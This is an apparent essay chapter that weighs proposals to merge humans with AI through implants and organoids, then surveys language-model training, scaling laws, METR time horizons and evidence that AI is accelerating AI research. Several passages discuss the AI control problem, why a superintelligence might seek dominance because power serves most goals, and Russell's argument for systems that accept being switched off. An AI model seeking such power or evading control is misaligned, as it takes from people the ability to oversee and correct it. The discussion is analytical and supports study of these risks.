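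At 10 bits per word, a book of 100,000 words contains about a million bits. At Musk's rates, a computer could transmit it in a millionth of a second, while a person would need about 28 hours. Musk still promotes implants as a way to help people keep up with superintelligent systems. *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reports that he recently presented his plan to make more of Neuralink's devices as part of this effort.

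Bostrom's point about the eye does not answer this, because the eye only takes information in, and people have no organ that sends it out nearly as fast. But Musk's figure measures how fast people type, not how fast they think of what to type. Speaking is two or three times as fast as typing, yet few people who dictate their letters get two or three times as much done, because they still have to decide what to say. A fast output channel would probably help most with things that people can imagine faster than they can describe, such as a shape or a tune.

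In his 2017 essay, Altman described two possible futures. In one, people are the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". They start it up, as a bootloader program starts a computer before handing over to the main system, and then fade into a side branch of evolution. In the other, they work out how to merge with it successfully. He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so it would be better to merge into "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else".

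He was vague about what merging would involve. He wrote that it could mean electrodes in the brain, or everyone becoming very close friends with a chatbot. He thought it had already started, with phones telling people what to do and social media feeds determining how they felt. He predicted that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces would all happen unless people destroyed themselves first.

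Altman assumed, without giving a reason, that AI would want to be the dominant species. Bostrom had given a reason to expect something similar, which is that power is useful for most goals. Altman also assumed that two parties who want the same thing must fight over it. People often share or trade instead, though more reliably when neither side is much stronger.

At the 2026 TED conference in Vancouver, the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix, who spent years building AI, described the merger of people and AI as the next "major transition" in evolution, a term biologists use for events in which separate organisms become parts of a larger one. The standard example is the mitochondrion, which supplies energy inside animal and plant cells and descends from a free-living bacterium that another cell took in. Phoenix's advice to "eat the AI", which appears in the summary of his *Why humans should merge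 with AI*, presumably comes from this example. He predicted that a colleague would get an implant first and others would hold out for a while, but in the end "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with", as the Center for Genetics and Society quotes him.

Others have openly presented merging as a way to compete with AI. On episode 222 of *The Jim Rutt Show*, Trent McConaghy discussed his essay on developing brain-computer interfaces faster, which he called "a pragmatic path to compete with artificial super intelligence".

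These arguments are stronger together. Nobody has shown that people can control a machine far more capable than they are, and Yampolskiy argues that full control is impossible. Preventing such machines would require rival companies and governments to make an agreement and keep it indefinitely. Merging needs no such agreement, because patients would pay for the first devices to restore lost abilities, and healthy customers would pay for later ones. Each step would therefore be worth taking even if superintelligence never arrived. Even implants that closed only part of the gap between people and machines would leave people better off than doing nothing.

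To refute this argument, a critic has to show that merging would not reduce the danger or would create new dangers.

### The human part as a bottleneck

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, objects that the human part of a joint system would become its bottleneck. Amdahl's law shows how severe this could be. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to take most of the time. If a person must do a fraction h of the work, and a machine does the rest m times faster than before, the whole job speeds up by

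S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/m)

Suppose a job takes 100 hours and a person must do 10 of them. A machine that works 10 times faster does the other 90 hours of work in 9, so the job takes 19 hours and the speed-up is 5.3 times. Even with an infinitely fast machine, the job would still take the person 10 hours, so the speed-up can never exceed 10 times. Licklider's record of his own working hours in 1957 gives a similar limit of 6.7 times. The table compares a person who does 10% or 1% of the work with a machine that works alone.

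| Speed of the machine | Person does 10% | Person does 1% | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

In the first row, having a person do 10% of the work halves the speed, which might be worth accepting for better judgement. In the last row, the machine alone is about a hundred times as fast as the pair. A partnership could therefore look competitive for years before falling behind.

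Musk's faster connection would speed up only the communication part of the human work. If the person spends four of their 10 hours reading and typing and six making decisions, a perfect implant would eliminate those four hours and raise the maximum speed-up from 10 times to about 17 times.

A defender of merging can reply that the person's share of the work isn't fixed. A minister can approve a budget without adding up the figures, and someone who made only one decision in a thousand could let the work go up to 1,000 times faster. But that person would be approving a lot of work they had never examined, and so giving up control to gain speed. The defender can also reply that slow partnerships could survive if the law required a human decision at certain points in everybody's work. This might well work, but it depends on the kind of general agreement that merging was supposed to make unnecessary.

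Even after a successful merger, a person would face the control problem again each time somebody built a better machine. Gans noted that an AI faces its own control problem when it switches on a stronger AI.

### Adding brain tissue

If the human part of a merged system is too slow, another option is to enlarge it. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares implants with organoids, pieces of brain tissue that scientists grow from stem cells. The organoids would be connected to a living brain to add capacity, either alone or together with an implant. The comparison uses a mathematical model and includes no experiments.

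In the model, an implant can add as much processing power as engineers can build. But Kitamura assumes that the thinking that makes a person's consent valid has to happen in that person's own brain. The brain also has to manage whatever it exchanges with the machine, so

I ≤ Φ

where I is the flow of information between brain and machine, and Φ is the capacity of the brain. A better machine does not raise Φ, so it cannot raise the limit on what its owner can knowingly agree to. Organoids can raise that limit because the model counts them as part of the brain. On the other hand, Kitamura assumes that a larger organoid is a greater threat to a person's sense of identity. The recommended compromise is to use both. If someone needs 10 units of extra capacity, an implant could supply seven and organoids three, which means less new tissue than if organoids supplied all 10.

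Kitamura then assumes that AI grows exponentially. People need no help until AI matches the brain. After that, an implant is enough until it reaches its limit, when they need organoids as well. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a brain has 100 units of capacity, and AI starts at 25 and doubles every year. AI matches the brain in year two, and an implant that is useful up to 400 units is enough until year four. By year ten AI has 25,600 units, and someone who relied on organoids alone would need the equivalent of 255 extra brains, which at 1.4 kilograms each is more than 350 kilograms of living tissue.

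The model avoids this difficulty by assuming that organoids can grow without limit if the engineering is advanced enough. Its measure of risk to identity includes only organoids, so implants count as no risk. Nobody has shown that an organoid would make a healthy person more intelligent. The argument about consent is more useful, and applies the bottleneck to judgement as well as speed. Somebody with a vast computer attached to their brain might get excellent results from it without understanding what they were authorising.

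### Whose goals would the pair pursue?

Linking people to a superintelligence does not give the two the same aims, and it could increase the superintelligence's power over people. A business owner who is always on the phone with an adviser hears more of the adviser's opinions, but the adviser still wants the same things as before. If the adviser is much cleverer than the owner and wants something different, the better connection mostly benefits the adviser.

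Altman's essay contains evidence for this objection. He wrote that he found it very hard to resist the algorithms behind websites and apps, that he had become extremely addicted to the Internet, and that he was angry and unhappy more often. This was part of his argument that the merge had already begun, but it also shows him losing some control to much weaker systems that reached him only through a screen. An implant that could also write signals into the brain might be harder to resist and harder to stop using.

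The company that runs the system may also have its own aims. In a Politico article that SoylentNews reposted, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that abusive platforms could use people's thought data to manipulate them without their knowledge. Anna Wexler, who studies the ethics of such technology at the University of Pennsylvania, says in the same article that neural data can't really reveal private thoughts currently, and that other data reveal as much. Wexler seems right about present devices. But a device that let someone think together with a superintelligence would have to read much of their thinking, so Schneider's warning applies to any merger that works as its supporters hope.

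Musk has a good reply based on the structure of the brain. The cortex does most of a person's reasoning, yet much of its activity serves drives that come from older, simpler parts of the brain, such as those for food and sex. Musk suggests a digital layer could serve both the cortex and these older parts in the same way.

But the cortex and the older parts of the brain evolved together in the same bodies, so a cortex that let its body starve would not have been passed on. Phoenix's comparison with cells also involves a shared fate, because a mitochondrion passes to the next generation only if its cell does. A company's AI serves millions of people at once and can outlast any of them, so nothing comparable ties its interests to theirs. *Cognition spaces* (2026) suggests that selection might act on tightly joined people and AI systems as units, favouring whatever makes the combination perform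 better. That would help people only if the best-performing combinations were also good for them. A mitochondrion has lost most of its ancestor's genes and cannot live outside a cell, and people in a successful merger might become equally dependent.

*Cognition spaces* sets a more practical condition, which is that the person can still monitor, interpret and constrain what the whole system does. It calls systems that meet this condition regulated hybrids, and says that without such controls people risk becoming dependent or losing autonomy. People could probably meet this condition with an implant that did one limited job. If they merged with a superintelligence, they would have to monitor something they could not understand, which is the control problem they had hoped to avoid by merging.

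### The same person, or the same species?

In *Artificial You* (2019), Schneider argues that people who merge with AI might not survive the process. Many supporters of merging think of a person as a pattern of information, much like a program, which could keep running on different hardware. She points out that, on this view, an enhancement that changed the pattern enough would end the person, even if the body stayed alive. Supporters therefore need to say how much change a person can survive, and she thinks nobody has a satisfactory answer.

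In 2001, Kurzweil asked whether a perfect copy of him would be him. Schneider's objection is different because an enhancement is meant to make a person think in ways they could not before, so the result is not supposed to be a perfect copy.

An obvious reply to Schneider is that people change enormously between the ages of five and fifty, yet we consider them the same person. The philosopher Derek Parfit went further and argued that strict identity isn't what matters, and that it is enough for a later person to continue one's memories, intentions and character. This answers Schneider if the changes are modest and gradual. It is less convincing if the machine part doubles every year, because the original memories and character soon become a tiny part of the whole. Supporters of merging therefore face a problem, because the changes that people would most clearly survive are too small to let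 them keep up with AI.

Torres objects to the merge because of what it could do to the whole species. In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres argues that uploaded minds could share memories and personality traits until the boundaries between individuals broke down. In Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Torres concludes that Altman wants humanity to avoid extinction by going extinct. The evidence includes Altman's 2016 statement to The New Yorker that he would love the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge, in which people upload their brains. Two years later he joined the waiting list of Nectome, a company that hoped to preserve brains for uploading.

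Torres is right that uploading everybody would leave no biological humans. But Altman described uploading as the extreme version of merging, and his essay also counts electrodes and friendship with a chatbot, neither of which creates a new species. Supporters can reply that a species can end without anyone being killed, if its members or their children change. Whether that is a loss depends on whether one values the species itself or only the lives of its members. If only some people merged, the species would survive, but it would live alongside something more powerful.

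### When refusing is expensive

Phoenix compared holding out against implants with holding out against smartphones. His prediction may be correct, but it also suggests that many people would get an implant without wanting one. Suppose two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and both score 0 if neither has an implant. Getting one takes 5 points off a person's score for the money, pain and risk involved. If only one colleague has an implant, the advantage adds 10 points to that person's score, for a total of 5, and the other scores −10. Each is therefore better off getting the implant, whatever the other does. But when both have one, neither has an advantage, and both score −5 instead of 0. Brooks's example of pupils with Internet implants works the same way.

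The best reply is that useful inventions usually do more than help one person beat another. If the implant also made each colleague's work 8 units more valuable, both would score 3 and be glad that everybody had switched. Reading and writing spread partly because illiterate people could not get good jobs, and few people now regret that they spread. But an implant would be harder to give up than a smartphone, which its owner can simply stop using.

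Children cannot consent to implants, but Alexandr Wang wants to delay having children until implants can augment them while their brains are still developing, according to Mint's *From Musk to Meta*. Neuralink's head surgeon, Matthew MacDougall, suggested that the capabilities Wang is counting on may not work as he imagines. The same column reports that annual venture capital investment in neurotechnology rose from $293 million to $2.3 billion in a decade, so companies are competing. Their customers aren't yet under the pressure that Phoenix described, because no implant gives a healthy worker an advantage on the job.

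Torres expects a different unfairness, in which the billionaires who own the technology would keep everyone else out. That is possible, but phone companies have earned far more by selling to billions of people than they could have by selling only to the rich. Early access might matter more than permanent exclusion. If ability helps people gain more ability, a group that merged five years before everyone else could use those years to secure its position.

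One participant in the *SRG 4* discussion replaced "machine" with "person" in Good's argument about the ultraintelligent machine. Good's proviso then requires the first ultraintelligent person to be docile enough to explain "how to keep them under control". People who had merged with AI would be as hard for everyone else to control as a superintelligent machine would be.

### Russell's objection

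Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, remarked in *Human Compatible* (2019) that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, perhaps they made a mistake somewhere along the way. He proposes changing the machines instead, by building AI systems that are uncertain about what people want and have to learn it from what people do. Such a system would have a reason to let itself be switched off, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that it is doing something the person doesn't want.

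Supporters of merging can reply that a remedy is no less useful because a mistake made it necessary. A smoker with lung cancer should still accept an operation. But nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so the better comparison is with someone who plans both to smoke and to have the operation. Musk, Altman and Wang all lead efforts to build the systems that people would need implants to survive. Schneider, in the article that SoylentNews reposted, calls the logic of having to merge with AI to survive "very twisted".

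They could answer, as Vinge did in 1993, that others would build superintelligence if they stopped. Altman wrote in his essay that progress towards it "probably cannot be stopped", but ended by calling for worldwide coordination to prepare for the merge. Slowing AI development would not require brain surgery, and governments that could coordinate well enough to manage a merge might be able to do that too.

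## 2020–2026: systems trained on the world's text

Minsky thought a person could learn about 3 billion bits in a century of study. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, which could translate, answer questions and write passable essays. Many people have since claimed that AI will outpace us by absorbing the world's data. Language models do process far more text than anyone could read, but they keep only a small fraction of it, and much of the recent progress has come from practice on problems with checkable answers rather than from more text.

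### Predicting the next token

A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start out random, so the model's output does too. Training repeats four steps.

1. A computer takes a passage from the training text, such as "The surgeon washed her", and feeds it into the formula without the word that follows.
2. The formula gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 25% for "hands", 5% for "face" and almost nothing for "piano".
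3. The computer looks up the real next token. If the formula gave it a probability p, the penalty is −log₂ p bits. For "hands" at 25% that is 2 bits, and at 50% it would have been 1 bit.
4. The computer works out whether a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower the penalty, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it.

Researchers call the average penalty the loss. Nobody has to label the text, because each passage already contains the answer, so developers can use almost anything that people have written.

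Many abilities help a program guess the next word. A program that can add will predict the end of a sum better than one that can't, and a program that keeps track of the board will better predict the moves in the record of a chess game. Superficial tricks help too. A program can guess that "hands" comes after "the surgeon washed her" from the last two words alone, without knowing what a surgeon does. So we can't tell just from how well a model predicts text whether it has learned such abilities or such tricks.

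The Chinese technology company Alibaba disclosed one of the larger training sets in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). It trained its models on over 30 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, then on about 5 trillion tokens of higher quality, and finally on hundreds of billions of tokens from long documents. The total is about 36 trillion tokens, or 27 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 70 years would get through about 3 billion words, so reading the whole set would take nearly 9,000 lifetimes.

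The same figures also show that the machine learns much less from each word than a person does. A child who hears 20,000 words a day has heard 73 million by the age of ten and speaks fluently. Alibaba's models trained on about 370,000 times as many words, though they learned much more than one language from them.

### How much the model keeps

"Absorb" can mean storing the text or learning the patterns that make it predictable. A pupil can memorise the answers to a hundred multiplication problems, but needs to learn how to multiply to answer the next hundred.

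In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation separately from pattern learning. They trained hundreds of models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so a model could improve its predictions only by memorising. As they added more data, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise 846 billion bits, or about 0.3% of its training text, which contains 270 trillion bits at about 10 bits a word. This is an extrapolation, because the models that Morris and colleagues tested had between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Alibaba's is more than 150 times the size of the largest. The 3.6-bit figure also doesn't hold for all models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar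 experiment on another family of models, which stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. To store all its training text, the model would have to hold more than 1,100 bits in each parameter, and a parameter normally takes only 16 bits of memory. Even if nine tenths of the text were repetition, the rest would not fit.

So the model has to generalise. When Morris and colleagues trained models on larger and larger datasets, the models memorised text until their capacity was full, then began to generalise and stored less about particular texts. A large model can reproduce a famous speech that appears thousands of times in its training text, but it has no record of most of the pages it processed. Even so, 846 billion bits is about 280 times what Minsky's student would learn in a century.

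### What twice as much text would add

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published a formula for how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. It appeared in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and people usually call it the Chinchilla formula after the model they built with it:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next.

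If D doubles, the data term B/D^0.28 shrinks by a factor of 2^0.28, or about 1.21. Doubling the data therefore cuts that term by only about 18%, and halving it takes about 12 times as much text. The effect on the whole loss is smaller still. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues reported, a model with 235 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens has

L = 1.69 + 0.055 + 0.066 ≈ 1.81

Another 36 trillion tokens would lower the loss to about 1.80. This extends the formula far beyond the models it was fitted to, so the exact values mean little. Small reductions in loss can also reflect large improvements in ability. If only one token in a thousand depends on a hard piece of reasoning, a model could get much better at that reasoning while its average loss barely changed.

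The formula is now mostly of historical interest. It recommended about 20 training tokens for each parameter, but Alibaba used about 150, because extra training improves a smaller model and smaller models cost less to run. Still, nobody has found a way to avoid the diminishing returns from plain text, so it is hard to see how training on more of it could cause runaway growth in machine intelligence.

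### Hinton on copies that share what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks made language models possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had come to think that digital machines might learn better than brains, because identical copies of a model can pool what they learn.

A developer can run 1,000 copies of a model on different computers and give each one a thousandth of the text. Each computer works out how its copy's parameters should change. The computers then average those changes and apply the result to every copy, so each copy benefits from text that only the others processed. For a model with 235 billion parameters of 16 bits each, one such exchange involves nearly 4 trillion bits, while a ten-word sentence carries about 100 bits. People have no faster way to teach each other than language, because nobody can send the strengths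 of the connections in their brain, and those strengths would be useless in a brain with different connections.

This goes further than Turing's 1951 suggestion that machines would sharpen their wits by talking, because the copies don't have to talk. The method also lets developers get through 205,000 years of reading in a few months. Bostrom pointed out that every brain stores concepts in its own way, so a person with an implant could not simply join the exchange.

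But the copies learn less than the trillions of bits they exchange. By Morris and colleagues' figure, the finished model can memorise less than a trillion bits, which is less than the copies send each other in a single exchange. Most of what they send consists of small, overlapping corrections. The method also works only between copies with the same parameters, so Anthropic's models can't pool their learning with OpenAI's in this way. And once a model is in use, what one copy works out in a conversation normally reaches the others only if the developer trains on it later. People pool knowledge slowly, but they have produced the world's text by doing so for several thousand years, and the copies would have little to share without it.

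### After the text runs out

That text is finite. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared the growth of training sets with the stock of public text written by people. In their 2024 revision, they projected that training sets would grow to about the size of that stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers kept training models on more text than the formulas recommend. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that the field had reached "peak data", since there is only one Internet.

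If he was right, a machine can't stay ahead of people just by training on more of what they have written. Villalobos and colleagues suggested ways to continue, including training on machine-written text, learning from fields with more data, and learning more from each token. Alibaba had already raised the share of machine-written text in the second stage of its training. Such text helps if someone filters it well, but otherwise the next model learns the previous model's mistakes.

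Reinforcement learning has probably mattered more. In this method, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. If 2 attempts in 100 solve a problem, the developer trains the model on those two, and the next version might succeed 5 times in 100. The solution need not appear anywhere in human writing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, credits this method with driving the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The method is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses what to study next, and it doesn't work if every attempt fails.

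So far the shortage of text does not seem to have slowed the leading developers. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's research from the inside. The investigators, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saw no sign that data would significantly slow progress in the next 12 months. They also said they had changed their minds about such bottlenecks several times. Anthropic redacted the details.

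### LeCun's case that text is not enough

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for computing with Hinton, doubts that any amount of text would produce human-level intelligence. He argues that people learn how the world works by watching it and acting in it. People rarely write down that a cup pushed off a table will fall, or how hard to grip an egg, because readers already know.

He supports this by comparing amounts of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the retina sends nearly 10 million bits a second, as Bostrom assumed, the child has received about 70 trillion bytes. Alibaba's 36 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, come to 144 trillion bytes. The child has therefore taken in about half as much raw data as Alibaba's text, which would take 205,000 years to read. Most of the child's data is repetitive, since one moment looks much like the next,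 and children born blind still learn how objects behave. But the comparison still shows that "the world's data" is a lot more than the world's text. Developers have begun to train on images and video for this reason.

LeCun has also argued that errors build up when a model produces one token after another. If each token has an independent chance e of sending an answer irrecoverably wrong, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

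(1 − e)^n

If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens is almost never right. Models now complete much longer work than that because they can recover from many errors. For example, a model can run its code and try again if the code fails. The objection is much stronger where a model gets no sign that it has made an error.

### Where machines are ahead

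Machines have advanced furthest in mathematics, which has the strictest checks. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified that the proof was correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic later used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

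This goes well beyond reciting text, since nobody had written such a proof. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his understanding of some of the mathematics. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" by the result but a little disappointed that so much of it came from a machine. He pointed out that nobody fully understands the argument yet.

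Test designers try to set problems that models can't yet solve. In July 2025, Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. ARC-AGI-3 is harder to pass by recalling text because it consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of the games, but the leading models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026. Models have improved a great deal since both launches, so these scores are a poor guide to how the newest models perform.

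The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same ones. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives all but the last of these values:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
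|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

By early 2026 METR was running short of tasks that the models failed. Measuring a horizon requires both tasks the model passes and tasks it fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest METR had. Its estimated horizon of 12 hours could have been anywhere from 5 to 66. METR therefore added much longer tasks and published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) gives the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as about a work week and the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.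 At that rate, a horizon of 12 hours in February grows to 40 in a little over six months, so the last two rows of the table are consistent. But METR only estimated how long people would need for the new tasks, so the latest figure is less certain than the early ones.

### Where they are behind

A 50% success rate is a low standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus pointed out that the horizon is much shorter if METR requires 80% success, and that neither version measures general intelligence. A project made of five week-long tasks, each with an even chance of success, would succeed on the first attempt about 3% of the time. This hardly matters when a computer can check the result, since the user can run the model again until the result passes. But a 50% success rate may save no time if a person has to check a week's work to find out whether it is any good.

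Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* found that AI could handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggested. It used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own researchers' use of AI. The tasks at which AI succeeded 80% of the time took a person about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for vague requests and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR's timings come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the code can be up to ten times faster, but that explains only part of the difference.

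A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if performance on real work improved as fast as METR's horizon, it would be only a year and a half behind. But Naam found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap was widening. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, and researchers may hand over harder and vaguer tasks as the models improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

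Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI ability.

Tasks that call for judgement are harder still. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the same month that GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains". *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi, quotes him and describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what its user wanted.

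Both descriptions can be true. Chalmers had warned that a measure of intelligence might track calculation well and wisdom badly, and training on checkable answers would produce that kind of imbalance. Machines now surpass nearly everyone in parts of mathematics and programming, and in every field they can take in far more text than any person can. They are still behind competent people in work where success depends on judgement.

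### Are AI systems speeding up AI research?

The intelligence explosion depends on AI research in particular. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. On a test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster, the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Tom's Hardware noted that all these figures were unaudited and came days after Anthropic filed to go public. Anthropic wrote that AI could not yet design and build its own successor.

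The amount of code is a poor measure of research, since eight times as much code may contain far fewer than eight times as many useful ideas. METR ran a more direct test using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and each further 1% took roughly $2,500 worth of work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run to cut it further. The best two achieved reductions of about 1% and 1.5%, and the gains reported by two older models were noise, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The contest's maintainer thought most of the models' ideas were usable in principle but many were not very original. However, people had already found the easy improvements, and Anthropic has since built stronger models for its own use.

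Anthropic's own assessment changed quickly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February case about the risks of automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the case, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before, because the models had begun to reach the maximum scores on its tests. On 10 November it announced in a stock market filing that it had met its own threshold for a doubling of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

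The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR interviewed staff and studied internal data, including results from unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the investigators. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been growing 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought AI probably accounted for most of the current acceleration.

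One reason for caution is that outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied, in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing it would show rivals how to go faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and was only 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Naam suggests that some of the speed-up was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and he cites two economists who attribute much of it to increased spending. The acceleration was much greater at Anthropic than in the field as a whole, which could mean either that Anthropic was catching up or that it had an early lead in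 using AI for research.

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out roughly as follows. Progress comes from adding computers and from improving software. Suppose each contributes half. If the growth in computing stays the same, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. But better software also requires experiments, which take computing power. If researchers' work and experiments matter equally, then

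rate of software progress ∝ √(research work × computing for experiments)

If computing stays the same, tripling the rate takes 3² = 9 times as much research work. Cotra allows for a smaller increase in the rate, which gives a range of about 4 to 9, but settles on roughly 10 because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who used its best internal model estimated their own speed-up at 12 times, although people are bad at judging this. The calculation also assumes that the rate grows with the square root of research work. If the exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5, a speed-up of about 5 would triple the rate.

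A doubled pace becomes an explosion only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring about another improvement at least as large. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this condition with elasticities, which measure the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities around each loop from better AI to faster research and back to better AI. If the product is 0.5, each gain is half the one before, so progress soon fades. If it is 0.9, a 10% improvement leads to further gains that bring the total to about 100%. If it is 1 or more, the gains never die out. Good's growth equation required a number of this kind, which he had no way to estimate.

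In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves but seemed to be getting stronger. METR's finding two months later is compatible with this, because a company can work twice as fast for a year with help from AI and still need new computers and staff to keep up that pace. Cunningham and colleagues also say AI systems might get better at raising scores on AI research benchmarks without getting better at most other valuable work. METR measured Anthropic's acceleration on well-specified tasks, so it could be this narrow kind of progress. In that case, Anthropic's models could keep improving at twice the old rate and still fail Epoch's test for an employee.

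## 2005–2026: whether people working with AI do better than AI alone

AI systems are better than people at some kinds of thinking and worse at others, so a person and an AI system together might do better than either alone. This is the mildest form of integration and the easiest to test, because researchers can give the same task to people, to an AI system and to the two together. Licklider expected such partnerships to last only until machines could do the thinking by themselves, and in chess they seem to have lasted little more than ten years.

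### Freestyle chess

In 1993 Vinge proposed that human-computer teams enter chess tournaments. Between 2005 and 2008 the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online tournaments in "freestyle" chess, in which players could use computers, books, club mates or grandmasters, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*. People began to call a team of humans and chess programs a centaur.

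Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first tournament. They had chess ratings of 1685 and 1398, and they used three ordinary computers running four chess programs. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that in the final they beat a Russian grandmaster and his strong partner, who also had computers, by 2½ points to 1½. Some of their opponents had ratings 1,000 points higher than theirs. Without computers, the weaker player in such a match should score about one point in 300 games. Garry Kasparov later concluded that weak players with a good way of using their machines could beat both a strong computer and strong players who used theirs badly. A four-game final is weak evidence for that, but Cramton and Stephen can't have been contributing mastery of chess.

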